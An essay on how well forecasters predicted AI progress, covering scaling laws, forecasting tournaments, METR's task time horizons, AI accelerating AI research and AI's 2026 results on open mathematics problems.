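The formula gives an error of 1.993 for Google DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion words and word parts. It gives a lower error, 1.937, for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion words and word parts. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, so the formula implied that DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little text. Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model.

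The formula does not relate a model's error to its exam scores. Chinchilla's error of 1.937 means that it typically gives the correct next word a probability of 14.4 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for Gopher. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored about 68 per cent and Gopher 60.

A skill can seem to appear suddenly even when the error rate falls smoothly. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time solves only 3 per cent of such problems. With 90 per cent accuracy on each step it solves 35 per cent, and with 98 per cent it solves 82 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability came from this kind of all-or-nothing marking.

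Their argument suggests that forecasters could predict more skills if they measured partial success. OpenAI did this in 2023 with GPT-4. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's final training error, and it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It could make the second forecast only because smaller models already solved some of those problems. The method doesn't work for a task that no existing model can do even in part.

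### Forecasting contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for the best forecasts of how AI would score on four tests by the end of June 2022.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
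| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters did well on the two tests of vision and badly on the two that relied on language. When they began, the best score on MATH was about 7 per cent and the test was only months old, so they had hardly any trend to extend. The 50 per cent score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared in the last days of June. A week earlier, the best published score was still about 7 per cent, so the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

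The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters" who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
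|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted.

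Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and the tournament's median forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. This is some evidence for relying on trends, although the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, for which such a program is bound to do well.

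Forecasters kept underestimating AI after these surprises. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. His forecast was higher than most on the panel he belonged to, but AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

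AI's economic effects were easier to predict. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or total output by now. A few people did overestimate how fast AI would progress. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme.

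### How long a task can AI do?

Most tests of AI stop being useful once models score close to 100 per cent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no such ceiling. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

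In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months since 2019. Someone who extended that trend for twenty months would have calculated:

1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times as long, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

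Extrapolating from a different period would have given a better forecast. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and applies each doubling time for twenty months.

| Doubling time | Period it came from | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
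|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average | 7 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | Reported in November 2026 | 47 hours |

Extrapolating the 2025 rate gives a figure close to the reported 27 hours. But nobody in August 2025 could tell whether a few fast months were a new trend or a temporary burst, and a longer record usually improves a forecast. Todd says he often used the midpoint of the two rates, which made his forecasts too low.

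The last row of the table overshoots, because going from one hour to 27 in twenty months requires a doubling time of about 4.2 months, not 3.6. One likely reason is that the tasks changed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short to measure the strongest models. The one-hour figure comes from the original tasks, and the 27-hour figure from new, harder ones.

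Cotra, who now works at METR, had the same problem. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5 to 66. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned her forecast as much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is much closer to her January forecast, but both forecasts concerned the old kind of task, so this doesn't settle which was better.

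The rate of doubling seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that reasonable changes to the method moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on the skill of the people who set the human times. That kind of error affects early and late models alike, so it mostly cancels out of the trend.

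But multiplying a task's length by the same amount doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the machines (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This may make some of the earlier progress look fast, though progress since March 2025 started above 30 minutes.

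Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while the companies' figures give about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold and 41-fold. Critics told him that some of the requests may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a forecast that was accurate for METR's tasks could be far too high for typical office work.

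The difference probably has to do with how easy the answers are to check. Companies now train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions, which works best when a computer can check the solutions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

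Unlike solar panels and airliners, AI can also speed up its own development. A METR study suggested in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Such extrapolations are very sensitive to their assumptions. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold each year. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the doublings take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... months. However many doublings are added, that total never reaches 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years. Actual growth must depart from the formula before then, but the formula can't show when.

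### Open problems in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics are the hardest to explain as the continuation of a trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

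The historical trend was no help. There had been fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or less than one a year, so extending that rate would have given less than half a solution in six months.

AI experts did little better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. An OpenAI system solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

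METR's trend would also have misled any forecaster who had applied it to mathematics. If the length of tasks AI could complete started at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in about September 2028. Yet AI was already solving problems on which mathematicians had spent many years. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and nobody had shown that a year of proving theorems is as hard for a machine as a year of programming.

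The best warning came from tests with known answers. AI went from failing most Olympiad problems to gold-medal standard by July 2025, and then rose from 40 to 94 per cent on FrontierMath in about nine months. These scores made it clear that AI was getting much better at mathematics, but forecasters had no past case from which to estimate how many open problems a model scoring 94 per cent would solve. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult exercises and having original ideas, which was a sensible guess before 2026.

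Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people were making predictions about AI that somebody was likely to be right.

Particular results surprised mathematicians, as did the number of results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a proof was "complete science fiction". Six weeks later the full hypothesis was proved.

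Forecasters can now start to extrapolate from AI's record in research mathematics, but that record is still short and uneven. OpenAI's model produced results on roughly 9 per cent of the about 4,000 problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the company had announced a rate of 45 per cent shortly before. A forecaster could therefore justify predicting that AI will solve either 90 or 450 of the next 1,000 problems, and would have even less idea which ones.
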